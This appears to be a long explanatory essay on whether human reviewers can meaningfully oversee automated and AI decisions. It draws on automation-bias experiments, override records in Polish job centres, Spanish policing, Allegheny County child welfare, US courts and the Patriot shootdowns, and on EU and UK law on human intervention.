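In a trial, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when an accurate AI system starts to fail, and whether making them judge each case first helps (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI, and told them it had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers controlled the advice, which was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

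The physicians' accuracy fell as the advice got worse, from 81% of recordings classified correctly in the first block to 58% in the last. Since all of the advice in the last block was wrong, they overruled the AI 58% of the time there, far more often than Anthropic's testers stopped a dangerous command. But most of them overruled it without realising how bad it had become. After the experiment, only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

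Half of the physicians had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. Their first answers were about as accurate in the last block as at the beginning, so they had not lost the ability to hear the difference. But after seeing the advice, they changed enough correct answers that 52% of their final answers in the last block were right, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the advice first. Over the whole experiment, classifying first did not improve results.

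As the AI disagreed with them more often, the physicians in this group lost confidence in their own judgement sooner than they lost trust in the AI. They had heard that it was 96% accurate, so they may have concluded that the mistakes were theirs. Schlicker and colleagues offer this explanation only tentatively.

The trial was small, and 18 of the 48 physicians were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. AI systems also rarely malfunction by being wrong every time. In the last block, the researchers deliberately paired sounds with the wrong images, so the results there may partly reflect confusing material.

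### Do the usual remedies work?

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced their over-reliance on it. The physicians' results show that this can fail when people trust the machine more than themselves. It also takes a lot of work, because the reviewer has to do the whole job again. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may still be worth doing to preserve diagnostic skill.

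Explanations have a mixed record as well. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes one earlier study in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice but no more accurate, and another in which they could make joint decisions less accurate. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. For example, a reviewer can quickly check an explanation that quotes the abusive message and the rule against it, but still has to do nearly all of the investigation if the only explanation is that a player's trading pattern resembled fraud.

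Daish and colleagues had better results with a different kind of explanation. They asked 48 people without relevant expertise to make parole decisions, sometimes with an AI's recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. People showed less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when they decided alone. The researchers had generated the bias figures at random, so the chart may have worked mainly by reminding people to think about fairness.

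In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested whether warnings, training or a partner would reduce errors. Some students worked in pairs, and some saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. Neither the prompt, nor a partner, nor training that told students they must verify each instruction reduced errors. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. But they still missed as many of the events that the aid had failed to announce.

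Telling people they are accountable may not be enough either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making airline pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so it isn't clear that an employer could produce the same effect.

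Rewarding people for finding errors has more support. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect. Few employers pay reviewers for catching errors, and a company that did so would also have to penalise wrongful vetoes to avoid getting a lot of them. A cheaper step is to stop penalising vetoes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a machine should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure throughput. Employers could also plant known errors among the real cases, which would make errors less rare and show who catches them.

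Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff to protect their attention, training them to recognise fatigue, and having them regularly practise the underlying skill. Their position paper did not test these measures. As a rough estimate from Anthropic's figures, reviewers would catch only about 17% of dangerous commands even if rotation kept them all as alert as at the start of a session. Rotation can undo the effects of a long shift, but it does not change how rarely reviewers encounter errors.

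### People also ignore good advice

People do not always defer to machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. Both groups rejected correct advice from an algorithm significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice, which they did less than 10% of the time. Psychologists call this reluctance to follow advice from algorithms "algorithm aversion". According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians also frequently dismiss correct AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions.

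Several of the experiments on deference also show some aversion to the AI's advice. Dell'Acqua's recruiters overrode the better AI so often that they did worse than it would have done alone. When Schlicker and colleagues' AI was still right 90% of the time, the physicians using it were right only 81% of the time.

People defer to other people as well as to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to go along with advice, which would also affect a junior reviewer checking a senior colleague's decisions.

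Some experts keep their own judgement. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, an automated aid improved the detection rates of novices but did not change those of professional screeners, which were already higher. The professionals had certified training and took recognition tests every six months. Few people who review automated decisions are trained and tested this way.

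Since people make both mistakes, telling reviewers to trust the machine less is a poor general remedy. They may veto more of the wrong decisions, but also more of the correct ones, which are far more numerous. Reviewers improve only if they get better at telling wrong decisions from correct ones, and for that they need information the machine did not have or use, such as a player's own account of what happened.

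## What happened where people could already overrule the machine?

Job centres, police forces and courts have let staff overrule automated scores for years. The figure that researchers most often report about them is the override rate, which mixes good vetoes with wrongful ones:

*override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × w*

Here e is the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, d is the detection rate, and w is the share of correct decisions that reviewers veto.

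Suppose reviewers overrule 1% of decisions. The machine might be wrong 1% of the time, with reviewers who catch every error and veto nothing else. Or it might be wrong 20% of the time, with reviewers who catch one error in twenty, leaving 19% of all decisions wrong after review. Reviewers who vetoed 1% of decisions at random would have the same override rate.

A low override rate can therefore mean that the machine is accurate, that reviewers defer to it, or that its builders have learned what reviewers reject and changed the machine to stop proposing it.

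### How an unused veto can change decisions

Hamilton thought that a president's veto would restrain Congress even if presidents seldom used it. The political scientist Charles Cameron developed a formal theory of this effect in *Veto Bargaining* (2000). In the simplest version, each side knows what the other wants. Suppose a programme costs $20 billion a year, Congress would like to spend $80 billion on it, and the president would like to spend $40 billion. If no bill passes, spending stays at $20 billion. That is $20 billion less than the president wants, so the president will accept up to $20 billion more than he wants, and will sign a bill for anything up to $60 billion. If Congress lacks the votes to override a veto, it does best to pass a bill for $60 billion, which the president signs.

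The president has vetoed nothing, but the threat of a veto has cut spending by $20 billion. A president who signed every bill would also have vetoed nothing, but the programme would cost $80 billion.

According to Cameron, real presidents veto bills because Congress is often unsure what they will accept and sometimes asks for too much. After a veto, Congress may come back with a more moderate bill, so a president may even veto a tolerable bill in the hope of getting a better one.

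With an automated system, the builders take the place of Congress. For the threat of a veto to influence them, they have to learn which decisions reviewers vetoed and why, be able to change the system, and lose something when a veto occurs. They also have to expect reviewers to find the bad decisions. If fixing a fault costs money, the builders have a reason to fix it only if

*coverage × detection rate × cost of a veto > saving from leaving the fault in*

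with the saving counted per bad decision. In the invented online world, a bad decision has only a 0.048% chance of drawing a veto from the forty reviewers. Each veto would have to cost the builders about 2,100 times what they save on each bad decision. That is possible if a single veto obliges the company to recheck every similar decision, but not if the reviewer just restores one account.

Retraining the administrator on past vetoes may also mislead its builders. The administrator will make fewer of the decisions that reviewers object to, but those aren't necessarily the wrong ones. Reviewers who can't follow a complicated trading record will rarely veto a mistaken fraud suspension. After enough retraining, the override rate could be close to zero while players still lost accounts to such mistakes.

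### Telling the explanations apart

An organisation can learn more by having independent experts redo a random sample of the cases reviewers approved. If the experts find many errors, the reviewers were deferring or didn't know enough to object. Time records help mainly when reviews are extremely short. An approval after 1.2 seconds, the average at Cigna, is too fast for an independent assessment, but a reviewer may also spend ten minutes on a file without questioning the result. Seeded tests directly measure the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

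None of this shows whether a machine was always accurate or became accurate because of vetoes, since in either case it now makes few errors and may have alert reviewers. To find out, the organisation needs a record of what the builders changed after vetoes and whether errors then fell. It could also stop reviewing one kind of decision for a while, tell the builders it has done so, and see whether those decisions get worse in later versions of the machine.

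Override rates also change as people get used to a system. Reviewers may come to trust it too much, stop paying attention to its warnings, or learn when it is reliable. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. The override rate in a system's first year may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in its fifth year.

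### Polish job centres

Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into categories, based on answers that a counsellor entered during an interview. It placed about a third of them in the category with the least support, and most offices had nothing to offer this group. Counsellors changed the category in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. At that rate, a counsellor with the average load of 234 people would have changed one or two. Later figures were higher, but still below 4%.

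Nobody could tell whether the program was accurate, because its categories were not based on any measurement of what people needed. The ministry had adjusted the formula until it sorted the unemployed into groups of a planned size. An expert who redid the approved cases would have had no correct answers to compare them with.

Some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, but counsellors had other good reasons to defer. They had to type a justification to change a category but not to accept it. When they made a change, the program displayed a warning that it recorded all changes, which the ministry could inspect. Interviews were also short, averaging 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

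But the override rate understates how much counsellors influenced the results, since they also chose which answers to enter. The form offered 22 reasons why someone might find it hard to take up work, but homelessness was not one of them. One counsellor entered "too much competition" for people whose main problem was having no address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the lowest category whatever the score. The unemployed person could not see the options or what the counsellor had ticked. A counsellor who got the desired category by choosing the answers had no need to override it, so the case would be logged as agreement.

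GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) likewise reports that many staff treated the computer as the final authority, while others considered its result along with everything else they knew and sometimes changed the category to suit the job seeker. In an official evaluation, 44% of staff called the tool useless for their daily work. If people think so little of a tool but almost never overrule it, they are probably not deferring out of trust. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, attributes the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human thinking.

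The system also reversed the incentives in Cameron's theory. An override gave the counsellor extra work and could draw the ministry's attention to them, but it had no consequences for the formula's designers. The government stopped using the system in 2019 because of a 2018 ruling by Poland's Constitutional Court, which followed a campaign by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights organisation.

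### Police and prisons in Spain

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will do so again. An officer goes through a long form with the woman who reported him, and the program turns the answers into a risk level. The level determines how the police protect her, from an occasional discreet check to a guard at her home. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), officers can raise the level by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

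In the same study, officers left 95% of scores unchanged. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reads this as 95% of officers leaving the score alone, and infers that they had handed their judgement over to the system. But the rate would be the same if every officer raised one score in twenty, and then no officer would be simply accepting every score.

VioGén is useful but makes many mistakes. In a 2017 study by the psychologist in charge of VioGén and his team, when a man who reoffended was compared with one who didn't, the program had given the reoffender the higher score in between 66% and 80% of pairs. So the low override rate isn't explained by near-perfect scores. Still, officers should change a score only if they can predict better than the program, and nobody has shown that they can.

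The deaths of women the police had rated low risk don't settle the question either. A leaked document from Spain's judicial council showed that 14 of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attackers had a low or "non-specific" rating. But the same psychologist estimated that about one woman in 10,000 is killed after making a report. Officers would have had to pick out extremely rare cases to prevent these deaths by overriding scores, and the count doesn't show what they knew at the time.

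One case shows how a score can influence more than one reviewer. In 2018, a woman in Castellón reported threats from her husband, some of which she had recorded. The police rated the risk as low. She then asked a judge to bar him from visiting their two daughters, and the judge refused, partly because of the police rating. Seven months later, he killed both girls. The officer and the judge could each overrule the score, but the judge's decision was not an independent check because it relied partly on the police rating.

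The number of cases doesn't seem to explain why officers changed so few scores. VioGén had handled about 600,000 cases by January 2020, and close to 30,000 people had access to it in 2018. That is about 20 cases a person over more than twelve years, although some officers must have had far more, and the police reassess each case repeatedly. The form takes a couple of hours. Expertise was scarcer than time. In 2017 the Guardia Civil, one of the two main national forces, had 654 specialists in violence against women and children, fewer than one per station. But Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the score less when their workload rises.

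The authorities have changed VioGén several times, so its builders do respond to failure. A 2019 version drew on a four-year study of which factors precede killings and almost doubled the number of high-risk ratings. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The New York Times, 2025) reported that the government announced another overhaul in January 2025 after questions about the system's effectiveness. Research and public criticism, rather than officers' overrides, appear to have driven these changes. Outsiders can't easily find out how many of the scores that officers left unchanged were wrong. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (The New York Times, 2024) reported that the government had not published comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit.

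Catalonia's prisons use a program called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Staff can change its result, but they reportedly disagree with it in only about 3% of cases. As with VioGén, the rate alone doesn't show whether staff agree because they checked the result.

### Child-welfare screeners who noticed bad scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff used their power to overrule a risk score when it was wrong. Screeners there answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since 2016, a program has given them a risk score based on the county's records about the family. For a time, a technical fault made the program miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw wrong scores on some calls without being told.

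*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the screeners' decisions with what the scores should have been. Screeners were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The fault was accidental, but it worked like a test with planted errors, carried out on real calls without the staff's knowledge.

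The screeners knew things the score left out. They had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's history themselves. The study compared the displayed score with a correctly calculated one, not with the actual danger to the child, so a screener who rejected a miscalculated score might still have made the wrong decision about the family. The screeners also didn't reject every bad score. The result is evidence that people can tell good scores from bad ones to some degree, not that they can replace a working program.

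In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) mentions the Allegheny result as an exception to a mostly discouraging record. Police officers in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. An officer comparing a face in a crowd with a photograph has little to go on except the two images the system has already compared.

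### Judges who often disagree

US judges regularly depart from risk scores. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and finds no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. In 2003, Virginia introduced a score that recommends which offenders should get an alternative to prison. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that its influence on sentences declined over time, whereas it should have grown if judges had gradually stopped thinking for themselves.

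The first field trial of a pretrial risk score tested the widely used Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases, with judges receiving the score in a randomly chosen subset. When judges had the score, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time. But having it did not significantly change how often they released people who went on to reoffend, or how often they were needlessly strict with people who did not.

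The score's influence is the difference between the 70% agreement rate and the rate when judges didn't see the score, because a judge who never saw it would also have agreed with it in many straightforward cases. The trial may also have missed effects that build up with use. Wang and Baiocchi point out that the same judge decided some cases with the score and others without it, so habits learned from the score could have carried over to the other cases. The trial's own test found no carry-over, but may have been too weak to detect it.

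Judges are in a better position to disagree with a score than Polish counsellors were. They hear from lawyers, read police reports and see the defendant, and overruling a score is an ordinary part of their work. They also face criticism when someone they release commits a serious crime, which gives them a reason to detain people whose scores favor release. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

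### Did overruling the machine improve decisions?

Researchers cannot easily judge whether an override was right, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. They get around this by studying courts that assign cases to judges at random. Some judges are more lenient than others, and the defendants they release indicate what similar defendants jailed by stricter judges would have done if released.

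Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used this method to study 62 judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10%, about six judges, did better.

To find out why, the researchers collected facts from the case files that the algorithm had not used. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, these facts helped to predict the successful judges' decisions but worsened predictions of the other judges' decisions. The successful judges were significantly less likely to release defendants who faced aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were significantly more likely to jail defendants who lived in another state, although an out-of-state address was a weak predictor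 of whether someone would offend or miss a court date. Both groups could see the same files, so access to more information was not enough to make a judge successful. This explanation is tentative because only about six judges were successful.

Earlier research also found that judges give too much weight to what stands out, such as the seriousness of the charge. Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court or be rearrested, and compared its predictions with judges' bail decisions. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones. In simulations, the algorithm could have cut missed court dates and rearrests by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing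 by up to 41.9% without adding to those failures. Even a model that copied the judges' usual decisions outperformed them, because it applied their standards more consistently.

Overrides can improve decisions when the algorithm performs poorly. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the field trial and found that the Public Safety Assessment alone would have made more mistakes than the judges and imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. Kleinberg and colleagues studied a more sophisticated algorithm, which they had built themselves. Whether a human veto helps therefore depends partly on which algorithm the person is overruling.

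Whether overruling the machine helps also depends on what counts as a good decision. In Virginia, judges departed from the risk score according to defendants' age, marital status and employment, usually to be more lenient. Always following the score would probably have led to shorter sentences and less imprisonment, but slightly more reoffending. A judge may reasonably think that a young offender is more likely to reoffend but also less to blame. A study that rates judges only on how well they predict reoffending would count the resulting leniency as an error.

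Green goes further, arguing from the poor record of overrides that officials should improve or stop using any algorithm they trust only as long as people overrule it often. Requiring a minimum override rate would not help, since reviewers could meet it by vetoing cases at random. But the results for the 62 judges suggest it might help to measure each reviewer's vetoes and give the power to those who use it well. That would be hard to reconcile with the independence of judges, though the company that runs the online world could do it easily.

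### The Patriot shootdowns

Operators of the US Patriot air-defence system could stop it from firing, but had very little time to do so. The Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and can fire at them largely automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. In both cases, the system had misclassified the aircraft as an enemy missile.

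A British board of inquiry found that the crew in the Tornado case had about one minute to decide. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, so the crew believed it was heading for them. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited the crew's contact with units that might have known the aircraft was friendly. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on false alarms.

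If the missile had been real and these operators had vetoed firing at it, it might have killed them. A reviewer faces no such danger from wrongly restoring a player's account, so they can wait for more information.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, giving Patriot units millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could lead to a shootdown. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training.

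### What the cases have in common

| Case | What people did | Volume | Time for a case | Their own information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Changed 0.58% of categories | 234 unemployed people per counsellor | 5.2 minutes on average | A short interview, mostly to fill in the form |
| VioGén, Spain | Kept about 95% of scores | About 20 cases per user in twelve years | A couple of hours for the first form | The woman's account, police records, witnesses |
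| Allegheny County | Followed wrong scores less often than correct ones | One call at a time | Long enough to look up records | The allegation and the family's history |
| US pretrial trial | Followed 70% of recommendations | 1,891 cases in the whole trial | A court hearing | Lawyers, police reports, the defendant |
| Patriot, 2003 | Failed to stop two shootdowns | Millions of possible misidentifications | About a minute for the Tornado | Very little beyond the system's own displays |

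Spanish officers had few cases and plenty of time for each but changed only about one score in twenty, so neither volume nor time accounts for the differences. The Allegheny screeners and the judges disagreed with the machine more readily. Both groups had information that the score lacked and were used to making the decision themselves. Still, most of the 62 judges made things worse when they disagreed with the machine. Reviewers seem to need information of their own to veto well, but they must also know which parts of it matter.

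If the forty reviewers see only the administrator's summary of why it suspended a player, they have little more information than the Patriot crew had.

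## What does the law count as real human intervention?

A company could employ reviewers who know very little about the decisions they review and still claim that a person makes every decision. This claim matters legally in Europe, where a company takes on extra duties if it decides about people entirely by machine. Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out what counts as real human involvement.

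### The rule and its three exceptions

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

EU regulators read the rule as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, although its wording suggests a right that people have to claim for themselves. The EU's Court of Justice agreed with the regulators in 2023. This matters when a machine makes millions of decisions, because many of the people affected will never know that a machine decided.

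The prohibition has three exceptions:

- Contract: the decision is necessary for entering into a contract with the person, or for performing one.
- Law: EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- Consent: the person has explicitly agreed.

A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not guarantee these rights when a law authorises the decision. That law must provide its own safeguards, which may differ. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

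Most of the administrator's 5 million daily decisions probably fall outside the Article, because removing one message or blocking one small trade rarely affects anyone significantly. Account suspensions are more likely to be covered, at least if the player earns money in the online world or has spent years building something there. Suppose 1% of the decisions, or 50,000 a day, are suspensions and all of them count as significant.

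The company would probably argue that it needs automated suspensions to perform its contract with the players, who have all agreed to the rules. EU regulators addressed this kind of argument in their WP251 guidelines, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. They accepted that the quantity of data can make routine human involvement impractical. Their example is a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and can't draw up a shortlist without first sifting them automatically. But they wrote that automation isn't "necessary" if a company could reach the same goal by other effective means that intrude less on privacy.

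### Before the decision or after it

The legal effect of human involvement depends on when it happens. If a person takes a real part before the company decides, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If a machine decides alone under the contract or consent exception, a person intervenes only afterwards, and only if someone affected by the decision asks.

At three minutes a case, reviewing all 50,000 suspensions beforehand would take about 417 reviewers. If one suspended player in ten asked for human intervention, the company would have 5,000 requests a day and need about 42. (How many people really complain is a separate question, and the share is often much lower.)

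But the company could also have 12 people click "approve" on every suspension after five seconds each. If that counted as human involvement, the company would have fewer duties than if it employed 42 people to hear appeals properly. It would no longer need an exception, and the players would lose their right under the Article to have a person look at the case, along with the special right to learn about the logic of the automated decision.

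### Token reviewers

In WP251, regulators warn companies that they cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies a machine's output without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and must consider all the relevant data.

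These requirements cover about half of Sterz and colleagues' test for effective oversight. Authority corresponds to causal power, and competence and data correspond to epistemic access. The guidelines contain much less about self-control and intentions. A reviewer with full authority, good training and the whole file might still approve everything after four hours of routine cases, or because a manager counts approvals.

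WP251 sets a similar standard for intervention after the decision, but adds that the reviewer should thoroughly assess the case, including any further information the person has supplied. A player who appeals a suspension can therefore give the reviewer information the administrator never had, such as an explanation for a sudden run of trades. Someone who approves the suspension beforehand usually has no such information.

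The Amsterdam courts applied these ideas to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software picked up signs of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków had looked into the cases and that at least two members had to agree before it deactivated an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as sufficient human involvement.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that the team's role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not talked to the drivers before deactivating them, nor had it made clear what qualifications and knowledge the staff had. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court treated automatic deductions from drivers' pay as automated decisions, along with the fraud scores and earnings profiles that Ola used in allocating rides.

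Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same team in Kraków, so it isn't easy to predict whether a court will consider human involvement real or symbolic. Uber also lost despite having a second reviewer. The appeal court objected largely to the lack of evidence, so the team may have done careful work that Uber documented badly. But the company has to prove that the review was real, and it would have very little evidence if twelve people had only clicked "approve".

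The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, takes a similar approach in its guidance on AI. Decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, so frequent agreement alone is not enough.

### Which step is the decision?

Many automated systems produce a score, and somebody else acts on it. The Court of Justice decided such a case, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and withheld the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since the bank decided whom to lend to.

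The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was worried that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The loan applicant could then demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would owe her nothing under Article 22.

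*SCHUFA* makes token reviewers less useful to companies, because pointing to the employee at the end of the process is no longer enough. But the court gave no percentage for "draws strongly". It also looked at how far the outcome depended on the score, which is separate from whether anyone at the bank was paying attention. By that measure, the Polish counsellors would closely resemble banks that follow a credit score, even though some of them shaped the result through the answers they entered.

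Reuben Binns and Michael Veale had described this problem two years earlier in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), an article about decisions that pass through several stages. They identified five complications, all of which could arise online.

A company may send doubtful suspensions to human reviewers and let the administrator handle the rest, which Binns and Veale call selective automation. The company can then truthfully report that people decide thousands of cases a day, even though no human was involved in the other players' cases. So we can tell little about any particular player's case from the average level of review.

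It can also be hard to tell which step is the decision. The administrator might give a player a fraud score on Monday, use it to restrict trading on Tuesday and suspend the account on Friday. Under *SCHUFA*, an early score can count as the decision, but only if the later steps depend heavily on it.

Another question is whether Article 22 applies based on a decision's possible effects or only its actual ones. A fraud check run on every player has no effect on most of them but seriously affects the few it catches. The company has to treat every check as significant if possible effects count, but if only actual effects count, it may not know whether Article 22 applies until it has seen the result.

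An automated first stage can also rule out outcomes before any person gets involved. If software rejects 990 applications and a recruiter then carefully reads the remaining ten, the 990 rejected applicants get no real human involvement. Binns and Veale's last complication is that focusing on the final step distracts from earlier ones, where a designer may have settled most of the outcome by choosing what the system measures. They doubted that courts or regulators could interpret the law clearly, fairly and consistently in many realistic cases.

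### What a person needs in order to contest a decision

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. An automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too great a risk.

The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough. The company might instead show how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. The Court of Justice based the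 right to an explanation partly on Article 22, reasoning that people need to understand a decision to give their view of it and contest it.

Volume is less of an obstacle to explanation than to review. The online world's administrator can easily generate an explanation for each of 50,000 suspensions, although the company has to make sure that each one describes how the system actually reached its decision. A player who learns that she was suspended for 30 trades with one other account can reply that the account belongs to her brother. The reviewer then has a specific claim to check, which may shorten the review.

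### What the tests demand at high volume

No court ruling or regulator's guideline discussed here sets a minimum review time, a minimum override rate or a ratio of reviewers to decisions. The tests concern what the reviewer can do and actually does, but they still rule out some reviews as too fast. A person can't consider all the relevant data about a suspension in five seconds, and Cigna's doctors would fail WP251's test if they really didn't open the files.

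The tests also apply to each decision separately. A reviewer who reads a random 10% of suspensions may learn a lot about how well the administrator works, but the other 90% remain solely automated because the reviewer took no part in them. To keep all its suspensions outside Article 22, the company would need people to review every one. Its forty reviewers can handle 4,800 cases a day, which is fewer than a tenth of the suspensions.

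Under Article 12 of the GDPR, a company has one month to tell people what it has done about a request under Article 22. It can take two more months if the complexity and number of requests make this necessary. With 5,000 appeals a day, the forty reviewers' backlog would reach the one-month limit after about two years. The deadline gives managers a reason to shorten reviews, because the rule sets no minimum reading time.

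Other EU laws come closer to regulating staff. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. Platforms must also have "sufficient" people to oversee the effects of their automated systems, though the Directive does not define "sufficient". Those people need the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection addresses the fear that kept some Polish counsellors from changing a category because of how a manager might react.

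The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers many decisions too minor for Article 22, such as removing a single message. When a user complains about one, the platform has to decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Requiring staff to supervise decisions is looser than requiring them to make each one, because one person could arguably supervise a system that handles a great many complaints.

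The Court of Justice has also ruled on a review process with a very high override rate. EU countries compare air passengers' data with databases and risk criteria, and a person has to check each match before the authorities act on it. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in 2022, the court noted that review had found at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches. It required clear and objective criteria for the reviewers, and held that their conclusion should prevail over the machine's. The court treated the false matches as a reason to insist on careful review. It did not set the override rate as a target for other systems, and the rate was high because the process searched for very rare offenders with a crude filter.

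### The AI Act, the UK and California

Article 14 of the AI Act regulates the design of high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment, credit and policing. Providers must build these systems so that overseers can override and stop them, and can remain aware of automation bias. In experiments, telling people to verify a machine's instructions did little to reduce their errors, so awareness alone may not help much. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

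When a system identifies someone at a distance by biometric data, such as a face in a crowd, Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A false match can also do the most harm in these uses. Two reviewers help most if they make different mistakes. If both have only the same two images, the second may well repeat the first one's error.

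The EU postponed the duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to December 2027 through a separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026).

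The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act puts the regulators' idea into statute but does little to define it. Ministers can specify by regulation what does and does not count as meaningful involvement, so they could in principle set a minimum review time without a new Act of Parliament.

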